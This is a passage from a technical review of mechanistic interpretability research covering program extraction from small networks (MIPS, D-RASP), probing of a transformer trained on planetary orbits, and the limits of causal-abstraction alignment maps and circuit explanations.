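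Other researchers prove guarantees only for a small range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that works on full-sized pretrained transformers, but each guarantee covers only slight variations on one input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins can depart from five small language models when words are replaced with synonyms. Their verifier can't yet follow a change through a whole model, so they analyzed each layer separately. In GPT-2, the possible error grew in later layers. The largest errors they could find also grew, so the increase does not come only from the proof method.

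They then retrained an autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer to resist such changes, which reduced the guaranteed error by about 90%. Even so, they could prove only that two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym, since a faithful description of an unstable model has to be unstable too.

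The choice of tasks also matters, because mathematicians had already used Fourier analysis and representation theory to study modular addition and permutations long before anyone trained these networks. The researchers therefore had many primitives to try, though they still needed several attempts to find the right combination. Hilton's colleagues had no comparable theory for their 432-parameter network, which they still do not fully understand.

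## Automatic extraction of programs with a fixed set of primitives

The researchers who studied addition, character counting and permutations mostly looked at a network first and then chose terms that suited it. Researchers can instead fix a programming language first, write a procedure that translates networks into it, and see which networks have short translations. They then can't adjust the vocabulary to fit a particular network, and they can count the failures as well as the successes.

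### From recurrent networks to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an early system of this kind, called MIPS, for recurrent networks, which update a memory vector h with each item they read:

new h = f(old h, next item), and output = g(new h),

where f and g are small MLPs. For each of 62 tasks, such as adding two binary numbers, MIPS looked for the smallest network that got every test example right. It then tried to interpret the memory vectors as whole numbers or bits. In the network for binary addition, 10,000 memory vectors fell into four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits: the digit to write and the carry. Once every cluster has a label, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table. For binary addition of digits x and y, it found

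digit = carry XOR x XOR y, and new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0.

This is the addition method taught in school, but in base 2. Michaud and colleagues used proof software to confirm that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

The readability of the programs depended heavily on the coordinates of the memory vector. For a network that adds up the last five items in a list, MIPS at first produced a program with updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. After a step that re-expresses the memory in simpler coordinates without changing the outputs, the program just stored the last five items and added them.

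MIPS found correct programs for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks failed to learn, so the other 30 networks had also learned theirs. In some of them, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables, so no simple formula fitted exactly, although a person could still see the pattern. Others stored continuous quantities, which a language of bits and whole numbers can't express. This is why MIPS failed on the networks that report the most common number in a list, and Michaud and colleagues suggest adding decimal numbers to the language. Researchers later found a three-line program, in a language with continuous variables, for a transformer trained on a very similar task.

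### A language that mirrors the transformer

That language belongs to the RASP family, small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Researchers had already compiled RASP programs into transformer weights. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead converted transformers into programs, but used modified transformers designed to be interpretable. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracted programs from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way. The paper's dialect of RASP, D-RASP, starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and has four main operations.

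| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | Scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one | Attention scores |
| aggregate | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by those scores | Attention output |
| element-wise operation | Applies any function to the variables at one position | MLP |
| project | Turns a variable into a score for every possible next token | Final step |

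The select operation compares a variable q at the current position i with a variable k at an earlier position s, using a matrix A:

score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s).

Huang and colleagues proved that they can translate a transformer exactly into D-RASP, given one assumption about how the transformer rescales its vectors. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it expands into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a select line. The attention head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become new variables for the next layer.

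The number of variables grows quickly because every route through the network gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, each variable produces four more, and each of these five gets a separate MLP output, for a total of ten. Two variables become 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 2,000 after three. In the fourth layer, each head needs a select line for every pair of variables, which adds 4 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16 million lines. The full program for a four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, while the network has about 3 million weights. An exact translation into a fixed language therefore doesn't show that a short program exists.

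### From 16 million lines to three

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections and check whether the outputs change. Each connection gets an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the variable passing through it with a constant. Training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones. The method starts with connections between whole components and moves on to individual routes and select lines, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

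The method next tries to replace each remaining matrix or function with one from a library of primitives, such as "same token", "one position earlier" or "keep only the largest value". Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program produces the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs. When the output is a sequence, every token has to match.

One of their tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. In slightly simplified notation, the extracted program is:

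```
1. a1 = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
2. logits = project(a1, same token)
3. prediction = softmax(logits)
```

For the string "banana", with a marker at each end, line 1 gives shares of 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", 1/8 for "b" and 1/8 for each marker. Line 2 turns the letters' shares into scores and ignores the markers, so "a" gets the highest score.

The method extracted equivalent programs from a one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, and from the four-layer network, whose full translation has 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks for this task from different random starts. After pruning, the networks had seven different patterns of connections, but all ten gave the same program, so a wiring diagram would have overstated their differences.

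Another program copies a list in which no number appears twice. It labels each position with the number before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current number and outputs the number there. If the network is copying 14, 23, 6, 9 and has just written 23, it finds the 6, which is labelled 23, and writes it. Attention heads that work this way are called induction heads, and researchers had already found them in language models. Every operation in this program comes from the library.

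The length of a program depends on the network as well as the task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on nested brackets with different limits on nesting depth. The program for depth 4 is shorter than the one for depth 2, because the depth-2 network gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight and needs extra steps to compensate.

Continued training can change a network's program. One network learned to copy lists in which single numbers could repeat but pairs could not. At an early checkpoint, it matched pairs using attention alone. Later, it used an MLP to represent every combination of three consecutive numbers, although it was no more accurate.

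### Networks that work on longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Getting the longer inputs right is called length generalization. Earlier research had led to the conjecture that transformers achieve it on tasks that have short RASP programs. An instruction such as "average over all earlier tokens" works at any length, but separate rules for the first 50 positions don't cover position 120.

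They trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each language, the network had to list the symbols that could come next. The table shows the results for the network that generalized best on each task.

| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Number | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Yes | 8 | 8 |
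| Algorithmic tasks | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks all fit the conjecture. The formal languages are weaker evidence, because three languages picked at random from the 17 would all be among the eight failures about 8% of the time.

The match between extracting a program and generalizing is also less exact when the random initialization varies. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. They extracted programs from 56 of the 80 networks, and 56 networks generalized, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

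The three algorithmic tasks on which extraction failed were parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of ones), binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. MIPS had found exact programs for parity and binary addition in recurrent networks, so both tasks have short programs. The transformers had not learned the tasks. The one trained on addition got only half its answers right, even at the lengths it had trained on.

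### What a failed extraction means

When the method fails on networks that do not generalize, Huang and colleagues treat the failures as findings about those networks. They argue that such networks may rely on heuristics, as Llama 3 8B seems to do with its heuristic neurons, and may have no short D-RASP program. They acknowledge that the method can also miss a short program that exists, but think this is uncommon.

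The five formal languages on which the network generalized but the extraction failed make this harder to accept. One consists of strings of zeros and ones that never contain 000. Its network made no mistakes even on the longest inputs, and an obvious short program solves the task by ruling out another zero after two zeros in a row. Among the bracket networks, the extraction worked for depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3. The depth-3 network might use a much more complicated method than the others, but a limitation of the extraction seems at least as likely.

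All five extractions failed because of layer normalization. Before each attention or MLP step, a transformer subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on everything in the vector, so the translation can't split the result into separate variables. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a fixed number:

(x − average) / (standard deviation) × γ becomes (x − average) × γ′.

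If the network's answers change too much, the extraction fails. Every failure in the main experiments came from this step, so the failures directly show that those networks need a changing divisor. A language with division by the standard deviation as a primitive might describe some of them briefly.

When Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks with layer normalization left in place, most still needed dense connections. This is better evidence for their interpretation, but a dense network can still have a short description, like the formula that Yip and colleagues found for hundreds of neurons. Pruning shortens a program by deleting parts of it, so it would not find a rule that generates many connections at once. It is also not an exhaustive search, so it cannot prove that no short D-RASP program exists.

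The 90% criterion is also much harder to meet for networks that make mistakes. Any correct program will match a network that solves its task at every length, but if the network fails on long inputs, the program has to make the same mistakes. A program with an independent 99% chance of matching each token will match a whole 100-token answer only 37% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and unreliable beyond it. When the program only had to match the network up to length 50, the extraction worked for three of them, so those three have short programs for the inputs they handle well. For the other three, replacing the divisor still brought the match close to zero, so even accurate answers within the trained range can depend on something D-RASP doesn't express briefly.

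Some of the successful programs are longer than they look, because an element-wise operation can be any function. Library primitives replaced 34% of the select operations in the published programs, 30% of the project operations and only 19% of the MLP operations. Huang and colleagues simplified the remaining matrices where they could, and interpreted the remaining functions by looking at their inputs and outputs.

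This works well for the depth-4 brackets. The program counts opening and closing brackets and passes the counts to a function taken from the network. On sample inputs, the function allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string if none are. That rule would fit in a line or two, but the extracted program still contains the network's function.

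The program for strings with an even number of a's is less informative. It has five lines, but the third is an unexplained function that does the whole task by computing whether the distance between the current position and the starting position is even. The program is short only if we leave out the function's definition, which consists of the MLP's weights.

Using more library primitives can also make a program less faithful. On average, the programs matched their networks on 95% of inputs both before and after the replacement. But the match fell from 92% to 80% for a network that finds the majority in three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. The most readable versions of these two programs fall below the 90% standard.

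### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

MIPS turns its lookup tables into formulas using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used the same technique to test whether a transformer had learned a law of physics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated solar systems that follow Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

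They then trained the model further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that gave its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance r. Newton's law is

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

For five random samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the search with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact law.

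Symbolic regression returns its best formula even if the fit is poor, so the five formulas are better evidence that no simple formula in masses and distance fits the transformer's predictions than that it uses five strange laws. The formulas also describe the model after extra training on force, a quantity it had never needed. A transformer could predict positions without calculating forces, just as Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force.

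Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that did not require finding a formula. They trained copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different values of these quantities, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same values. This is more general evidence that the model does not organise orbits by the quantities used in Newtonian mechanics.

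In a similar test on models trained on Othello, they found that the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A description based on sets of legal moves might therefore suit these models better than the expected one based on the full board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's problem to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. In the trained model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map of positions, the model could not reliably work out distances, let alone forces.

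They trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet and a fixed sun. They gave the models coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the models learned to handle their own errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

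| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Calculating the force is useful to a model limited to two positions, because the force determines the acceleration. A model with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The models with more positions also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A search for Newton's law would therefore work least well on the most accurate models, even though "fit an ellipse and follow it" is also a short program.

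Liu and colleagues trained new models on different data, so they did not show that the original transformer fits ellipses. Their probes show what information is present in the new models but not whether the models use it, and an R² of 0.9 means that each kind of model also contains much of the information associated with the other method. They did not extract any formulas. Probing also requires researchers to know in advance what to look for, as they point out, and both candidates here came from 17th-century astronomy.

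### Extraction from full language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to a large language model. The method requires learned position vectors, which GPT-2 has but most newer models don't. By the same count, the full program for even the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, would have more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but only if the early stages remove most of the connections.

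Layer normalization may be less of an obstacle. Other researchers have fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without it, with little loss of performance, although a program extracted from such a model would describe the altered model. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They suggest it might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a reason to look for them.

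In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) extracted programs for individual attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They gave a language model a summary of where a head attends and had it write Python programs to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They then ranked the programs by how well each predicted the head's attention on new sentences. With fewer than 1,000 programs, the median overlap between predicted and real attention was as high as 70% on a collection of simple children's stories.

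Hayes and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the models' attention heads with the programs. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average, or about a fifth of a bit per token. The models also kept their performance on several question-answering tests. This is direct evidence that readable code can perform some of the computation in a pretrained language model. However, the programs describe only which tokens the heads attend to. They leave out the information that the heads copy and everything in the MLPs, which do much of the arithmetic in Llama 3 8B.

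## When a wider vocabulary can describe anything

Adding division to D-RASP might make some of the failed extractions succeed, but every new primitive also makes it easier to describe a network in terms that have little to do with how it works. Choosing which activations represent each variable carries the same risk, because a clever enough choice can itself perform computation that the description attributes to the network.

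### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. The alignment map, φ, defines what matches what. It converts a layer's activations h into an equally long list of new variables, and it has to be reversible. Swapping a variable works like activation patching, with a conversion before and after. The researcher converts the activations from a base prompt and a source prompt, copies the relevant entries from the source into the base, and converts back:

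new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_source)).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

Hierarchical equality is a common test case. The network is given two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. For AA BB the answer is yes, but replacing the result of the first comparison with the one from CD EE should change the answer to no. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that learned this task. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons, but they found a variable for each after rotating a layer's activations.

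Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because a nonlinear map might compute something that the network itself has not computed. Later layers also multiply the activations by matrices, so they can easily read a variable that lies along a fixed direction. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used to find the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, learns only a set of perpendicular directions. That is enough for the number helix, because researchers can swap all the directions that contain it. But linear maps can miss some variables, such as those in the small recurrent networks that Geiger and colleagues mention, which store each item of a sequence at a different order of magnitude along shared directions.

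### Algorithms matched to untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can take any form, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task, because some reversible map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network. The proof assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that each input produces different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

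These assumptions let the map work as a lookup table. The activations differ for every input, so the map can identify the input from them. At least one set of activations produces each output, so the map can send each swapped combination to activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts. For the carry in sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, such a map might need two entries for each of the 10,000 sums, one with the real carry and one with the carry changed. That makes 20,000 entries, twice as many as in the table of answers.

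Sutter and colleagues built such maps from reversible neural networks to see whether training could find them. They started with a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality. Linear maps matched the two comparisons much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made them. Flexible maps matched them almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer indicated a location. The most flexible map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

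They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences about two people. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the larger models learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size and scored 100% on untrained models. An untrained model has no method for this task, so the map must have supplied one. Linear maps were a better test, since on the largest model their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, though it was sometimes higher.

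The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. Every kind of map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object in the equality task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible maps were too small for this algorithm.

### A carry that Llama may not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Suppose that one direction in a layer records the gender of a sentence's subject, and another makes the next verb singular or plural. The model never connects the two, because English verbs don't depend on gender. On these two axes, "man" is at (−2, −1) and "woman" is at (2, −1), and a negative second coordinate gives a singular verb. Suppose a researcher takes the component of "man" along the diagonal halfway between the axes and replaces it with that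 of "woman". This adds 2 to both coordinates of "man", which moves it to (0, 1) and makes the verb plural. The swap seems to confirm that the model has a rule that women take plural verbs, but it has no such rule.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to find this absurd rule in Pythia 1B, and the resulting swaps strongly affected the verb. They call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that one exists for some linear map whenever the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. The proof for rotations needs stricter conditions.

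A more plausible example is the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier researchers had looked for it in two-digit sums with rotations and failed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which can read a variable along one direction, b, and write it along another, a:

new h = h_base + a × (b · (h_source − h_base)).

Someone who suspected Llama of using the school method of addition would naturally test this by swapping the carry from one sum into another. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation that swaps a single direction has to use the same direction for both. With the new map, the swaps succeeded.

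The researchers then moved activations around the plane that contains a and b. Sums with and without a carry were far apart along one diagonal of the plane, but moving along the other changed the answer by 10. The activations from real sums all lay in the middle, where the answer did not change. Removing the plane lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also train maps in which the "carry" changed the answer by amounts other than 10. When they trained the same kind of map on a real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the prompts already lay in the regions that produce the right verbs.

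A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so Llama 3 8B may use the plane even though accuracy dropped only slightly. But the model may not compute a carry, since adding with circles doesn't require one and swapping the model's units neurons usually failed to pass one to the tens column.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests, even when the network is small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

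The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that could each produce every right answer on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had fewer spare neurons.

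Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either node alone reproduces every output, so there are two smallest circuits. Both are misleading because the network uses both nodes. Changing one node at a time exposes this. If X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the circuit containing only A outputs 0, but the real network still outputs 1 because B is still 1.

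Larger models have the problem too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, because a large network contains so many possible circuits that some of them give nearly the same output by coincidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

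Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an explanation could help predict or control a network without being the only one. One example is enough to show that a short program can reproduce a network's behaviour, however many others exist. But a claim that the network follows one particular algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives.

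### The cost of a map and its reach

One reply to the non-linear dilemma is to penalise complex maps. Researchers who trained probes had faced the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn the task itself. They proposed limiting what a probe could memorise or counting its description length, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Counting the map's length, like counting a dictionary's, would rule out the 20,000-entry map for the carry but not the parasite feature. The parasite feature's two directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, only twice as much as a genuine variable with one direction.

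Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that had not appeared in training, and accuracy was low, even though a variable that records who is giving something should work for any name.

Geiger and colleagues put this kind of generalisation at the centre of their account. They discuss a system for hierarchical equality that compares the first pair, then computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, without comparing the second pair separately. The first comparison and the final answer together imply the result of the second comparison, so a map can present that result as a variable. Geiger and colleagues accept this as an implementation of the two-comparison algorithm, because the map lets a researcher control the system as the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every such implementation is a good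 explanation. A child who really compares each pair should succeed with arrows after learning with shapes and faces. They cite evidence that linear maps can help predict whether a language model will handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. On this view, which maps to allow depends on what the explanation has to predict.

Another question is which differences between explanations matter. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare networks without naming their algorithms. They alter parts of each network that don't affect the task, producing many variants with the same algorithm, and measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart.

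They tried this on six handwritten methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting methods. The score therefore separates major differences in method from minor ones without anyone having to choose a vocabulary first. But it depends on linear comparisons, so it shares some of the assumptions behind linear alignment maps.

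### Several algorithms for different inputs

A description can also fail because it tries to cover every input with one algorithm. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. In the first four layers, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet started adding. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers did better than the hypotheses that it had added either of the other pairs, but it worked for only some swaps.

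They therefore let different algorithms cover different inputs. At a given layer, the model might already have added the first two numbers in some sums and still hold all three separately in others. Any input that no such algorithm fits goes to a trivial one, which computes the whole sum in one step. The trivial algorithm passes every swap but reveals nothing about the steps. Pîslar and colleagues then measure two quantities:

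- faithfulness, which is the interchange intervention accuracy within each algorithm's share of the inputs;
- strength, which is the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial algorithm.

Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning them all to one detailed algorithm gives 100% strength but usually lowers faithfulness. To find the best compromise, the researchers test each algorithm on pairs of inputs. They start with the inputs that swap successfully with the most others and add more as long as faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold.

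The gain was clearest on a second task, with 64 logical expressions. When perfect faithfulness was required, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs. Combining the stages before and after the model applies one of the operators raised coverage to 75%, and another combination raised it to 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs, with or without combining. A single algorithm can therefore score 80% even if it is exactly right for only half of the inputs.

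A description that combines several algorithms falls between a single program and thousands of separate rules, but it can fit a network's behavior just because it is flexible. Assigning each of 1,000 sums to one of two algorithms takes 1,000 bits if the assignments follow no pattern, as many as describing the whole digit method for addition. A rule such as "use the first algorithm if the first number is at most 3" takes far fewer. Pîslar and colleagues used the same swaps to choose the assignments and to measure faithfulness, so they did not test whether a simple rule could assign new inputs.

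Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added that test in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They gave Gemma 2 2B lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a cup. They proposed that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. This explanation worked for the first three statements and the last, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier given only the position could sort new questions into those two groups, and swaps within the group it predicted would succeed worked 90% of the time. With a classifier that used the model's own features, they worked 98% of the time. The boundary therefore reflects something in the model, but the explanation still doesn't cover how the model finds answers in the middle of the list.

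Failures can also point to a missing variable. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r" and began with a description that had no intermediate steps. Swapping the answer at an early position worked 78% of the time, and the inputs split into two groups according to whether "p and q" was true. Adding that as a variable and repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(p or r) and (q or r)", which gives the same answer as the original for every input. The researchers widened the vocabulary only where the old one had failed, and they kept a new variable only if further swaps supported it.

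### Tests for a new primitive

These results suggest several ways to check whether a new primitive describes a network or merely fits it. The table applies these checks to findings about language models and small networks.

| Test | A finding that passes | A finding that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The fit disappears for scrambled data or an untrained network | GPT-J's number helix, which had no effect when fitted to numbers in random order | Flexible maps, which also match untrained Pythia models |
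| The description works on new inputs | The same helix, on numbers left out of the fit | Flexible maps, when the names are new |
| Removing the structure damages the behaviour | The six directions for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count | The carry plane in Llama 3.1 8B |
| One definition serves several purposes | The 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B shares between sums, hours, months and weekdays | The unexplained function in the D-RASP program for even numbers of a's |
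| The description predicts mistakes | Claude's counting heads, which strings such as "@@" distract | Llama 3 8B's rule labels, which explain its wrong answers poorly |
| The description shortens a proof | The corner formula for permutations, in about half the networks | The coset account of the same networks |

A finding can pass one test and fail another. The carry swaps in Llama worked on sums held out of training, so testing on new sums did not expose the problem. To find it, the researchers had to look at where the real activations lay and remove the plane. Removal can also mislead. In the network with two copies of its input, deleting either copy changes nothing, although the network uses both.

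The fourth test is the closest to a test of length, because a definition that serves several purposes can save at least as much length elsewhere as it adds to the dictionary. Llama's 28 neurons pass this test. But Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers only by enlarging the circles tenfold, so the circles may be only part of the right description of what the neurons compute.
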